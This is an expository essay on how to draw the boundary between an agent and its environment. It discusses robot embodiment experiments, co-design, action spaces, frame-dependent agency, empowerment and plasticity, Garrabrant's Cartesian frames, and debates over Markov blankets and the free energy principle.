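A policy that knows $c$ exactly may still have something to learn about its body. Przystupa and colleagues studied a policy that receives a full description of each limb, including its mass, its joint limits and the limbs it connects to. They trained it on 100 simulated bodies, then tested it on six new ones, before and after five million steps of practice on each. They also trained other policies from scratch on each new body. The policies were rewarded for running fast, and the table shows their rewards averaged over the six bodies.

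| Terrain | Description only | Description and practice | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| flat | 2,416 | 4,432 | 3,535 |
| uneven | 1,267 | 2,574 | 1,573 |
| obstacles | 1,512 | 2,969 | 2,137 |

Given only a description of the body, the policy scored about half as much as it did after practising with it. On average it did worse than a policy trained from scratch on that body, though on two of the six bodies it did better on every terrain. In the worst case, it scored 137 with one body on uneven ground before practice and 2,001 afterwards.

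This is consistent with the contextual model, which implies only that a good policy can be written as a function of $s$ and $c$, not that a network will find that function after training on 100 bodies. More bodies appear to help. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) reports that, after training on about 1,000 bodies, the best policy could control a real Go2 and a real humanoid without further training. Still, the results suggest that knowing the facts about a body is different from being able to use it.

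Przystupa and colleagues also tried leaving the policy unchanged and training a small network to rewrite its observations. On uneven ground, this raised the average from 1,267 to 1,993. The extra network could count as part of the agent's mind or as a better set of sensors, and the choice would not affect how fast the robot runs.

### Learning a body along with a policy

In these experiments the learning algorithm cannot change the robot's body. Ha (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design*, let the algorithm change the body as well as the policy. In a standard simulation, the dimensions of a robot's legs are part of the environment's code. Ha turned them into adjustable parameters and put them in a single list $w$ with the weights of the policy network. The algorithm drew 192 versions of $w$ at random, ran each one 16 times, and shifted the distribution towards the versions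 that received the most reward. Each version fixed the robot's dimensions for the whole run.

One of the robots was a four-legged "Ant" with 36 adjustable leg dimensions, each of which could change by up to 75%. Over ten repetitions of the experiment, its average score was 3,139 with the standard body and 5,267 with a learned one. A two-legged walker on difficult terrain improved only from 300 to 326, but in the run that Ha describes in detail, it solved the task in 12 hours with a learned body instead of 40 with the standard one. Extra parameters normally make a search longer, so the shorter time suggests that some bodies are much easier to control. Ha also rewarded walkers for having small legs, and on easy terrain one still solved the task with 8% of the original leg area.

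Ha's method could only adjust an existing design. It also shows that the control rule depends on a timescale. The walker cannot change the length of its legs during a run, so the legs are part of the environment in Sutton and Barto's sense, but between runs the algorithm changes the legs and the policy in the same way. *Jointly Learning to Construct and Control Agents using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) takes a similar approach, in which the body acts through the transition function and the policy receives the body's design as input.

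Researchers now call this *co-design*. Wang and colleagues write the problem as one search inside another:

$$\omega^* = \arg\max_{\omega} R(\pi^*_\omega, \omega), \qquad \pi^*_\omega = \arg\max_{\pi} R(\pi, \omega),$$

where $\omega$ is a body, $\pi$ a policy and $R$ their performance together. The inner search finds the best policy for a given body, and the outer search looks for the body whose best policy does best. This is expensive, because even a small change to the body can make the old controller useless. Nor can engineers easily perfect the body first and the controller afterwards. *Identifying and Exploiting Structure in Robot Co-Design* (2026) analysed four tasks and found that, among the better designs, quality varies along directions that change body and controller together.

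A common solution is to treat designing the body as a series of actions. In *Bridging Body and Brain* (2026), each episode starts with a policy that edits the body step by step, first its layout and then its dimensions. A control policy then takes over, and the body stays fixed. The two policies have different interfaces. The body is part of the environment for both, but only the first has actions that change its design, such as lengthening a leg. *LACE-CRAFT* (2026) describes related methods in which a language model proposes changes to the body and the reward together.

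Some of these designs now work outside the simulator. *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (Yu, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) describes robots built from modules that each contain a motor, a battery, sensors and a processor. A search algorithm chose three designs in simulation, and the finished robots walked over grass, sand and mud without further training. A separate policy, trained on examples of damage, kept a five-module robot moving after amputations that were not among those examples.

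### What the same action means on different bodies

Robot policies can issue their actions at several levels, much like the driver whose actions could be muscle twitches or destinations.

| Action | What carries it out | How it depends on the body |
|---|---|---|
| motor torque, such as 6 newton metres at the elbow | the motor | a heavier forearm accelerates less |
| joint target, such as an elbow angle of 90 degrees | a controller that calculates torques | a longer arm puts the hand somewhere else |
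| end-effector pose, such as the hand 0.7 m straight ahead | a solver that finds joint angles, then the controller | a short arm cannot reach |
| language command, such as "pick up the cup" | a model that selects or generates movements | some robots have nothing to grip a cup with |

At the second level, the controller typically applies a torque of

$$K_p\,(q^* - q) - K_d\,\dot q,$$

where $q^*$ is the target angle, $q$ the actual angle and $\dot q$ the speed of the joint. Li and colleagues used $K_p = 20$ and $K_d = 0.5$, so a motionless joint that was 0.3 radians short of its target received 6 newton metres. A policy that issues joint targets therefore never has to learn this calculation, but it has to learn what the controller does with its targets.

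Suppose one robot arm has two 0.3 m links and another has two 0.4 m links. Both receive the same joint targets, with the upper arm horizontal and the elbow bent upwards at a right angle. The first hand ends up 0.3 m out from the shoulder and 0.3 m above it, and the second 0.4 m out and 0.4 m above. If the policy instead outputs a target for the hand 0.7 m straight ahead, the longer arm can reach it, but the shorter one, which extends only 0.6 m, cannot. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Physical AI* that a command can be ambiguous even on one body. "Move 2 cm along the x-axis" means one direction relative to the robot's base and another relative to a hand that has turned.

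Whether a robot's actions are specified as joint targets or hand poses affects how well it learns. In *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained more than 500 models to imitate human demonstrations and ran over 13,000 trials on real robot arms. With plenty of data and training on a single robot, joint targets usually did better than hand poses. When each action specified a change from the current position, the stronger of the two main types of model scored an average of 88.0 with joint targets and 82.9 with hand poses. Hand poses did better when the policy had to work on two makes of robot or started from a model trained on other data.

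Feng and colleagues explain that hand poses leave out the details of a particular robot's joints. In the formalism, the solver between the policy and the motors becomes part of the environment, and it makes two different bodies respond more alike. But the solver sometimes fails, and the policy must work despite its errors. Earlier comparisons do not favour one level either. *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (2026) cites one in which torque commands transferred better than joint positions from simulation to a real two-legged robot, and another in which torque commands performed worst on a simple two-joint arm.

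### Changes that a context variable misses

The experiments so far support treating the body as part of the environment, at least as an engineering approach. But some changes to the body are hard to represent in $c$. A robot that gains a limb also gains actions and sensors. The definition of an interface fixes the sets $A$ and $O$, whereas in the contextual model the actions $A^c$ depend on the body. *Evolving Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that controllers with a fixed number of inputs and outputs perform poorly when the body mutates, which forces extensive retraining.

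One remedy is to make the sets large enough for every body. Gao and colleagues describe a policy whose actions have 128 slots. Each slot has a fixed physical meaning, and a robot uses only the slots that apply to it. An amputation causes no formal difficulty, because the command to the missing leg still exists but does nothing. But a kind of limb that nobody allowed for has no slot. Przystupa and colleagues instead apply the same network to every limb, so the number of limbs can vary, but someone still has to decide what each limb can sense and do.

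Damage to the computer that runs the policy is a more serious problem. In a simulated test of robot policies, *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that changing three carefully chosen bits in a policy's stored parameters reduced its success rate from 88% to 0%. Changing 300 random bits did no harm, so an accidental failure of this kind is very unlikely. It is still possible, because *PHOENIX* (2026) explains that cosmic radiation and low voltage can both flip bits in ordinary hardware. A flipped bit changes the policy itself, as heat does when it damages the thermostat's circuit board, so no value of $c$ can represent the damage.

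The robot experiments could hardly have revealed this problem. Li and colleagues put their batteries on the robot's back, not on its circuit board. Yu and colleagues call each of their modules a complete agent, but once they had joined several modules, a single policy controlled them all over WiFi. That policy ran on a remote computer, so cutting off a leg could not damage it. The walking policies were small enough to run on a module in principle, and if they had, an amputation might have removed the policy too. A robot that treats its computer as safe may also fail to model its own destruction.

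Human designers also chose the interface in all of these studies. The network on the Go2 estimated joint limits and trunk mass because Li and colleagues had chosen those quantities. Co-design gives the machine more freedom, but *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning* (2026) observes that most such studies still leave the controller's set-up to the designer's judgement. None of the robots had to find a boundary between itself and its environment, so the success of these methods is weak evidence about whether such a boundary exists.

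In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) propose a definition that covers the missing cases. They define an agent as sensors, a policy and actuators, and count it as embodied if these parts belong to the environment's state. An agent is *sensitive* to a condition of the world if that condition changes how its sensors, policy or actuators work. Restricting a leg affects the actuators, amputating a module removes sensors, and flipping a bit affects the policy. On this view, embodiment comes in degrees, so a simulated animal that needs food to keep its eyesight is more embodied than one whose eyesight never changes.

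Unlike Sutton and Barto, who put sensors and motors outside the agent, Christov-Moore and colleagues put them inside it. They also keep the whole agent inside the environment, so their boundary does not divide the world into two separate parts. They hope that agents with vulnerable bodies will adapt better to new situations and come to care for others. They report no experiment of their own, and the evidence they cite about care is mixed. In one study, simulated agents helped a partner only when the partner's needs formed part of their own drive, and observing those needs was not enough.

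The definition also seems too easy to satisfy. Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that an ordinary simulated learner is embodied to some extent, because rewards from the environment change its policy. But those changes follow from the history and the learning rule, so a function $\lambda$ that takes in the whole history includes them, whereas a bit flipped by radiation does not follow from the history. The definition would be better if it counted only changes that bypass the agent's percepts. A simulated walker would then be embodied in relation to the server room, where its parameters are stored in memory chips, but not in relation to its simulated field, which can affect it only through percepts.

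## The boundary as a choice of description

The engineers who built these robots decided in advance which parts counted as the agent. Some researchers think such a decision cannot simply be wrong, because a system has no single correct boundary. Ashby held a version of this view, calling the line between organism and environment partly arbitrary. Recent work extends the view to whether something is an agent at all, and some mathematics now describes what changes when someone redraws the boundary.

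### Four conditions for agency

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's question of what principle could decide whether a rock, a thermostat or a robot is an agent. They define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and they adapt four conditions for it from earlier philosophical work. The system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that checking each condition requires a prior commitment, and that the four commitments together make up a *reference frame*.

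The boundary between an agent and its environment can be drawn in more than one place. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person using a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person, depending on the activity. Someone feeling their way along a dark corridor uses the stick much like a hand, while someone looking for a scratch on the stick treats it as an object. The boundary of a learning program could likewise enclose a whole neural network and the random number generator that feeds it, or only the network's last few layers. Nan Jiang has shown that important quantities change with this choice.

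The second condition separates a bird flapping its wings from a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it, because the wall's movement originates in the ball and its operator. But tracing an action to its source requires a causal model, and whether something counts as an agent can depend on the choice of variables.

Goals are harder, because anyone can describe anything with an output as having a goal. One could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since every policy then does equally well. Some further principle has to distinguish meaningful goals from meaningless ones. Dennett's was to ask whether it is useful to explain the system in terms of goals.

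Whether a system adapts depends on which changes in its behaviour count. A thermostat switches the heater on when the room gets cold, so it is adaptive if any change of output counts. If only a change in its rule counts, it isn't adaptive, because it always responds to the same reading in the same way.

### Whether the choice is arbitrary

Abel and colleagues say repeatedly that the choice of a frame is arbitrary, but most of their argument supports only the weaker conclusion that many boundaries are plausible. Nobody would draw a boundary around half a thermostat and a passing cloud, so calling a boundary plausible implies a standard that excludes most of the possibilities. Several good choices may remain, but it doesn't follow that any choice will do.

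The boundary is also a special case, because moving it changes which system is being described. A person and a person with a stick are two different systems, so it isn't surprising if they have different powers. Similarly, a suitcase weighs more with books in it, but we don't conclude that its weight depends on an arbitrary commitment. Abel and colleagues anticipate an objection of this kind and reply that their case doesn't rest on the boundary alone, so it depends more on the other three conditions.

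Of those three, the argument about goals seems the best, but evidence can narrow the choice of goal considerably. If somebody opens a window in winter, a working thermostat switches the heater on, while one whose output never changes does not. The goal of keeping the room warm predicts this difference, whereas a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Abel and colleagues themselves claim only that behaviour leaves the reward open "without intervention". Opening the window doesn't settle what makes a goal meaningful, but it counts against some answers. People who use the two standards for adaptation can agree on all the facts about the thermostat, including that its output changes and its rule does not. They disagree only about whether a change in output counts as adaptation.

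The term "reference frame" comes from physics, where a quantity can depend on the frame without being arbitrary. A train has one speed relative to the platform and another relative to a passenger, but physicists can convert between the two, and some quantities are the same in every frame. Abel and colleagues give no rules for converting between frames. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames for later. They also leave open how to choose a frame. One possibility they mention is to turn Dennett's idea into a principle and choose the frame that predicts or explains the most, which would make the choice non-arbitrary if it worked.

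*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) presents the opposing view, that an agent must determine its own goals or norms. It argues that requiring an outside agent to define a system's boundary leads to an infinite regress, presumably because the outside agent needs a boundary too. This would be a serious problem if drawing a boundary around a system made it an agent. But a system could meet the four conditions relative to a frame that nobody has adopted, just as a tree has a height in metres whether or not anyone measures it. The paper focuses on how a system initiates actions and sets aside how it might determine its own boundary.

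### Swapping the agent and the environment

Because the functions $\lambda$ and $e$ have the same form, swapping the sets $A$ and $O$ turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. In the thermostat example, the room becomes an agent whose actions are cold, warm and hot, and whose observations are whether the heater is on or off. Its policy is the table of probabilities that previously described how the room warms up and cools down.

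This is natural when the environment is another player, as in chess, and odd when it is a room. The reason seems to be that someone built the thermostat to keep the temperature pleasant, but nobody built the room to produce any particular sequence of switch settings. The functions $\lambda$ and $e$ contain no information about such goals.

In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel and colleagues use the symmetry to measure influence in both directions. *Empowerment* is the influence of an agent's actions on its observations, and *plasticity* is the influence of its observations on its actions. Both are amounts of information. Over the first $n$ steps, the empowerment of a particular agent in a particular environment is

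$$I(A_{1:n} \to O_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i};\, O_i \mid O_{1:i-1}).$$

Each term measures how much the actions so far reveal about the next observation to someone who already knows the earlier observations. For plasticity, actions and observations are swapped. Abel and colleagues also extend the formula to periods that start later or differ in length.

An agent's plasticity is therefore its environment's empowerment, and vice versa. If Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's bets are Bob's observations, so her influence on him and his openness to her influence are the same quantity. Giving Alice more chips gives her more possible bets, which raises both her potential empowerment and Bob's potential plasticity.

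The paper's main theorem is that the sum of an agent's empowerment and plasticity cannot exceed the most information that its actions could carry, or the most that its observations could carry, whichever is less. At that limit, one can increase only if the other decreases. Suppose an agent presses one of two keys at each of ten steps, and one of two lamps lights up after each press. If the agent presses at random and the lamp always matches the key, its empowerment is ten bits and its plasticity is zero. If the lamps light at random and the agent always presses the key that matches the last lamp, its empowerment is zero and its plasticity is nine bits, since the first press has no lamp to match. The total cannot exceed ten bits for any arrangement of these keys and lamps.

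This is because an action that copies an earlier observation reveals nothing new to someone who saw that observation. Only the part of an agent's behaviour that its observations don't explain can add to its empowerment. The limit applies when both measures cover the same stretches of actions and observations, so an agent can take in information in one period and exert influence in another. Abel and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, the lever has no effect and the light changes at random, so the mouse can only watch. In rooms further to the right, the light depends more on the lever than it does in the rooms before them, and less on chance.

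However, the theorem does not imply that a responsive controller must be a weak one, because low empowerment does not mean poor control. After the history (on, cold, on, warm), the unreliable thermostat switches the heater on with probability 0.2, and its choice carries about 0.36 bits of information about the next reading. The reliable thermostat always switches the heater off at that point, so its choice carries none. Its readings determine everything it does, so its empowerment is zero throughout. By this measure, a thermostat that makes random mistakes has more influence on the room than one that does its job.

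Empowerment can also be defined as the largest influence that any agent in some set could have, which avoids this result. This definition gives the thermostat's switch a sensible score, but the score describes what someone could do with the switch, not what this thermostat does. Abel and colleagues acknowledge a similar oddity in plasticity, which is always zero in an environment without randomness. If a fixed textbook were a pupil's whole environment, the pupil would have no plasticity, however much the book changed the pupil's behaviour. They suggest that measuring the environment's effect on an agent's limited memory, instead of on its actions, would help.

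They also speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. Because an agent's plasticity mirrors its environment's empowerment, and the reverse, the environment of any such agent also has some of both. The room would then be an agent whenever the thermostat was. Someone who thinks the boundary is a choice of description may accept this, but we cannot use the criterion to determine which side of a boundary the agent is on.

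### Worlds, choices and tables

Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has developed a more exact way to compare boundaries. Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) criticises models that take an agent's inputs and outputs as given, because they assume one way of dividing up the world. Garrabrant instead starts with choices and derives something like inputs and outputs from them.

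A *Cartesian frame* over a set $W$ of possible worlds is a triple $(A, E, \cdot)$. Here $A$ is the set of ways the agent can be, $E$ is the set of ways the environment can be, and the dot is a function that combines one of each into a world:

$$\cdot : A \times E \to W.$$

$A$ has a new meaning here, since its members can be whole policies and not just single actions. Likewise, a world can be an entire history. A small frame fits in a table with a row for each way the agent can be and a column for each way the environment can be. In the example from Garrabrant's slides, *Cartesian Frames* (2020), it will either rain or be sunny, and the agent may carry an umbrella.

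| The agent | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| always carries an umbrella | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| never carries one | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| carries one only in rain | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| carries one only in sun | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

An agent that doesn't know the weather has only the first two rows. An agent that knows it has all four.

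A property of the world, such as "the agent has an umbrella", is a set $S$ of worlds. The agent can *ensure* $S$ if some row lies entirely inside it, and can *prevent* $S$ if some row lies entirely outside it:

$$\exists a\ \forall e:\ a \cdot e \in S \qquad\text{and}\qquad \exists a\ \forall e:\ a \cdot e \notin S.$$

If both are true, $S$ is *controllable*. Either agent controls whether it has an umbrella. Either can also ensure that it isn't caught in the rain without one, by always carrying an umbrella. But the agent that doesn't know the weather doesn't control whether it stays dry, because it can't prevent staying dry. It has no row that leaves it wet whatever happens. The agent that knows the weather also controls whether its umbrella matches the weather.

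A property $S$ is *observable* if the agent can make its choice depend on $S$ in every possible way. That is, for any two rows $a_0$ and $a_1$, there must be a row that gives the same worlds as $a_0$ whenever $S$ is true and the same worlds as $a_1$ whenever $S$ is false. With all four rows, rain is observable. For example, "carries one only in rain" matches the first row when it rains and the second when it doesn't. With only two rows, no such combination exists, and the agent can observe only the two trivial properties, the one true in every world and the one true in none.

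### Why control and observation exclude each other

No agent can both control and observe the same property, provided that there is at least one possible environment. Suppose an agent could choose whether to carry an umbrella and also observe whether it has one. It would then need a row that means "if I have an umbrella, act like someone who never carries one, and otherwise act like someone who always does". In rain, this row would leave the agent without an umbrella if it had one and with an umbrella if it had none. Both cases are contradictory, so the row cannot exist.

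The same contradiction arises whenever a column has some worlds inside $S$ and others outside it, so every column must lie entirely inside or entirely outside an observable property. For a controllable property, one row lies entirely inside and another entirely outside, so every column contains worlds of both kinds. No property can therefore be both observable and controllable if the table has at least one column. The agent can *ensure* an observable property only if it holds in every world in the table, whatever the agent chooses.

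Rohin Shah, who summarised the theory in the *Alignment Newsletter*, explains that the environment must have complete control over anything the agent observes. This is close to the result that an agent's plasticity is its environment's empowerment. But such control is not sufficient for observation, since the environment determines whether it rains even if the agent cannot tell.

"Observe" has an unusual meaning here. A powerless bystander has only one row, which trivially carries out every conditional policy, so the bystander observes everything. An agent that can pick any world it likes observes nothing. Garrabrant grants that this is counter-intuitive, but argues that because the theory is about choices, the nearest thing to an input is whatever a choice can depend on. That definition is reasonable for the purpose, but it leaves out much of what we ordinarily mean by seeing, such as seeing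 a lamp we have just switched on.

Both notions also depend on how finely we describe the world. Shah uses the deliberately unnatural example of the atmosphere as an agent that "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, while the ice sheets either melt or don't. The world is hot if sunlight is trapped and the ice sheets melt, neutral if only one of these happens, and cool if neither does. Under this description the atmosphere controls nothing, because either choice can lead to a neutral world. If we also distinguish neutral worlds by which of the two events happened, the atmosphere controls whether sunlight is trapped.

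The definitions determine exactly how these answers change. A row lies inside a coarse property if and only if it lies inside the same property in finer terms, so adding detail never removes control, but it can remove observation. Suppose the worlds in the umbrella example record only the weather. The first two rows are then identical, and even the agent that doesn't know the weather trivially counts as observing rain. Once the worlds record the umbrella again, it no longer does. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* lacks conversion rules of this sort. Such rules show that a fact can depend on a frame without being arbitrary, since what the agent controls can be calculated once someone has specified the rows, the columns and the level of detail.

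### The meteor

Garrabrant adds a third column to the umbrella table for the case where a meteor strikes before the agent is born. Every row gives the same world in this column. The agent controls a property only if one row lies entirely inside it and another entirely outside. Since the meteor world is in every row and cannot be both inside and outside a property, the agent no longer controls anything. It can still ensure some things, for example that it carries an umbrella if there is no meteor. It also counts as observing whether the meteor strikes, because its choices make no difference in that column, even though it would never exist in that case.

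A frame can therefore include the agent's absence, which the pair $(A, O)$ cannot express. But this means that a thermostat that could lose power before it is ever switched on also controls nothing, however unlikely that is. An operation called *assuming* fixes this by deleting columns. If we assume there is no meteor, the agent controls its umbrella again. Nearly every real agent could fail to exist, so almost any claim about control will need an assumption like this, and the person describing the agent has to choose it.

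### Agents inside agents

Swapping the rows and columns of a frame's table gives its *dual*, in which the agent and environment change places. The weather is now the agent, with two options, and the person with the umbrella is its environment. Every frame has a dual, so the theory allows us to treat weather as an agent. Shah says the atmosphere should not be modelled as one, but this judgement comes from outside the theory.

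Frames are more useful for describing agents that overlap. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of *subagent*. An *additive* subagent has the same environment as the original agent but fewer options. For example, suppose a driver can take the seaside road, the highway or a country road, and then promises not to take the country road. The driver after the promise is an additive subagent of the driver before it.

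A *multiplicative* subagent is like one member of a team. Suppose either Alice or Bob can press a button, and the worlds record only whether someone has pressed it. The two of them as a team control the button. Alice's own table looks like this:

| | Bob presses | Bob doesn't press |
|---|---|---|
| Alice presses | pressed | pressed |
| Alice doesn't press | pressed | not pressed |

Alice can ensure that someone presses the button but can't prevent it, so she doesn't control whether it is pressed, and neither does Bob. Shah points out that the team's frame can't be recovered from the two members' frames, because each member's frame is also consistent with a third person who might press the button. If the description of each world included who pressed the button, the ambiguity would disappear.

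Garrabrant and colleagues describe the relation between a team and its member with a function of three arguments. Let $x$ be what one member does, $y$ what the rest of the team does, and $z$ the state of everything else. Then

$$(x, y) \cdot z \;=\; f(x, y, z) \;=\; x \cdot (y, z).$$

The agent is the whole team on the left-hand side of the equation and one member on the right, where the rest of the team is part of the environment. Both sides describe the same world, with the brackets in different places. The equation also covers some of Sutton and Barto's driving examples. If $x$ is the choice of a destination, $y$ the handling of the car and $z$ the traffic, the agent is the whole driver on the left and only the part that chooses the destination on the right.

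*Externalizing* means moving a choice from the agent into the environment, and *internalizing* means the reverse. Shah gives the example of Alice deciding whether to cook or eat out, and then choosing a recipe or a restaurant. If we externalize the first decision, the remaining agent is told whether to cook or eat out and chooses only the recipe or restaurant. Internalizing that decision gives back the original Alice. But the operations don't always undo each other. Externalizing the rain does nothing, since it is already outside Alice. If we then internalize it, we get a frame in which the agent can choose the weather, which is mathematically as valid as any other frame.

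### What frames leave out

The most important thing the frame omits is time. A row can be a decision made in a moment or a plan for a year, and the frame doesn't show the order in which things happen. This matters because agents learn as they go. In a chess game, Alice knows Bob's first move when she chooses her second, but that move isn't observable in the frame for her whole game because her own first move can't depend on it.

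Shah explains that we can recover the order by externalizing Alice's first move once she has made it. Bob's first move then becomes observable to the agent that remains. Repeating this gives a series of frames in which Alice controls less and observes more. We have to know the order of the moves to decide what to externalize, so in this example the method only represents an order we already know. Garrabrant returned to time in a later theory, finite factored sets, which he discusses in the AXRP podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021).

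Frames also have no probabilities, so an unlikely meteor counts as much as a likely one. Garrabrant and colleagues leave probabilities and a full treatment of how much the agent values each outcome for later work. A frame shows what an agent could do but doesn't predict what it will do. Shah adds that the theory starts by assuming free choice, so it cannot be applied directly to deterministic physical laws, and that nobody should expect to use it to find agents inside a neural network.

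The theory also gives no rule for choosing between frames. In a later post, *boundaries vs frames* (2022), Garrabrant distinguishes dividing up objects from dividing up possibilities. Suppose the world consists of two coins. If we draw a boundary between them, we describe the world by how each coin landed. But we can also describe the same four possibilities by how the first coin landed and whether the two coins match. Each pair of answers picks out exactly one possibility, although no object corresponds to the match. Unlike a boundary around physical parts, a frame can divide the world in this second way.

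Garrabrant thinks this freedom is necessary for describing things like genes, memes and algorithms, which have no fixed set of atoms. Garrabrant once hoped to find a single true way of dividing up the possibilities and no longer expects to, but still predicts that some frames will be more "predictive/productive" than others.

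## The boundary as a fact to be discovered

A cell has a membrane whether or not a biologist models it. Some researchers therefore hold that the physical or causal structure of the world fixes at least some boundaries between agent and environment, and that a good enough method would find them. They have looked for such boundaries in patterns of statistical independence, in experiments on how systems adapt, and in the rules of simple artificial worlds.

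### Markov blankets

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the *Markov blanket* in 1988 as a tool for reasoning with probabilities. Let $I$ stand for some internal variables, $E$ for external ones and $B$ for whatever lies between them. $B$ is a Markov blanket for $I$ if someone who knows $B$ can learn nothing more about $I$ from $E$:

$$P(I \mid B, E) = P(I \mid B).$$

In a network whose arrows run from causes to effects, the smallest blanket of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) adapts an example of Pearl's about a burglar alarm. A neighbour, John, has promised to phone if the alarm rings, but he has tinnitus and sometimes phones when it hasn't rung. Anyone who knows whether the alarm rang and knows about the tinnitus can work out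 how likely John is to phone, and learning that a cat set off the motion sensor would not change that estimate.

A thermostat gives a network with an inside and an outside:

$$\text{room} \to \text{reading} \to \text{circuit} \to \text{switch} \to \text{room later}.$$

Suppose the reading is either cold or warm and is correct nine times in ten. The circuit calls for heat with probability 0.9 after a cold reading and 0.2 after a warm one, and the switch obeys the circuit nine times in ten. If we know only that the room is cold, the probability that the circuit is calling for heat is 0.83. If we know only that the room is warm, it is 0.27. But if we know that the reading is cold and the switch is off, the probability is

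$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = 0.5,$$

whatever the temperature of the room. The reading and the switch are therefore the circuit's blanket.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston divides a blanket into *sensory states*, which have external causes, and *active states*, which don't. Here the reading is a sensory state and the switch is an active state, so the blanket matches the thermostat's usual interface of observations and actions. This division followed from the network and the choice of the circuit as the inside, so nobody had to specify in advance which variables were observations and which were actions.

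### Friston's claim about living things

Friston's *free energy principle* states that any system that keeps itself organised behaves as if it were minimising a quantity called variational free energy. If $y$ stands for the sensory states, $x$ for the hidden states of the world, $p$ for a model of how the two are related and $q$ for the system's current estimate of $x$, the free energy is

$$F = -\ln p(y) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(x)\,\|\,p(x \mid y)\big).$$

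The first term measures how surprising the sensory states are under the model. The second measures how far the estimate is from the best one available, and it is never negative. A system can reduce the second term by improving its estimate, which Friston identifies with perception. It can reduce the first by acting to receive less surprising sensory states.

This account requires a separation between inside and outside, which the Markov blanket provides. Allen and Friston wrote in 2018 that a system exists only as long as it conserves its boundary, "known technically as a Markov blanket". Others have used blankets to mark the limits of minds, species and the biosphere.

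Much of this work goes back to a simulation in Friston's *Life as we know it* (2013). Particles in a "primordial soup" affected one another over short distances, and a third of them could not exert electrochemical forces on the rest. Friston recorded which particles affected which, took the eight most densely connected as the inside, and identified their blanket. The blanket particles surrounded the eight like a cell membrane.

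Bruineberg and colleagues do not find this surprising. The forces were short-range and the particles were crowded together, so whatever affected a clump directly was bound to be close to it. They also point out that the number eight seems arbitrary, and that Friston left out the Newtonian forces between particles when he worked out the connections. One could add that any other eight neighbouring particles would also have had a blanket, so the simulation doesn't show how to find the inside, only how to draw a blanket once someone has chosen it.

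### What the critics object to

Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish "Pearl blankets", which belong to a model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries in the world. They compare the first to contour lines on a map and the second to mountains. They object that researchers move from one to the other without giving an argument.

The "other direct causes" in the definition of a blanket also create a problem. Suppose a householder can turn the thermostat's switch on by hand, and that the reading is warm and the switch is on. The probability that the circuit is calling for heat is 0.69 if nobody has touched the switch, but 0.2 if the householder has pressed it, because the switch's position is then no evidence about the circuit. The hand therefore affects the probability even when the reading and the switch's position are known, so it belongs to the circuit's blanket.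 The householder's reasons for pressing the switch are external, so by Friston's rule the hand is one of the thermostat's sensory states.

Bruineberg and colleagues make the same point with the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer and a command from the patient's brain can each activate the spinal neurons that move the leg. If the brain's command is the inside, its blanket includes the hammer as a sensory state. If the spinal neurons are the inside, the blanket includes anyone who moves the leg by kicking it.

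A more detailed network would avoid this. The hammer stretches a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal along a nerve, so the blanket would contain the nerve signal and not the hammer. But one can keep adding closer causes until the boundary has shrunk to the chemicals at the nearest synapse, much as a strict reading of the control rule shrinks the agent to nothing. Statisticians usually choose the simplest network that predicts the available data well. That choice depends on the data and on the purpose of the model, so Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that the blanket does too.

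Some defenders reply that a blanket marks a real boundary only if the system inside it minimises free energy. This condition does not exclude many systems. Researchers have described Watt's governor, the spinning device that regulates a steam engine, as minimising free energy, and have modelled the Earth's climate system as a blanket around the planet. Bruineberg and colleagues doubt that many people will accept either as a mind.

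### The mathematical dispute and the replies

*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) challenges the mathematics. One problem, as Bruineberg and colleagues explain, is that Friston identified blankets from a table of which parts affect which, and such a table does not guarantee the independence that Pearl's definition requires.

What a table of influences identifies as a blanket may not be a blanket in Pearl's sense. Suppose a lamp goes on or off at random every second, and the inside and outside of some system each copy what the lamp did one second ago. Only the lamp affects either of them, so the table makes the lamp the blanket. But the inside and outside always match, because they copied the same earlier signal. Someone who sees only the lamp's current state has an even chance of guessing the inside correctly, while someone who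 also sees the outside will always guess correctly, so the lamp does not meet Pearl's definition.

In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) reply that some of the criticisms are correct but that none undermines the principle. According to Bruineberg and colleagues, Friston's later work adds constraints that deal with the inconsistency. These constraints may well repair the mathematics, but somebody still has to show that real organisms satisfy them.

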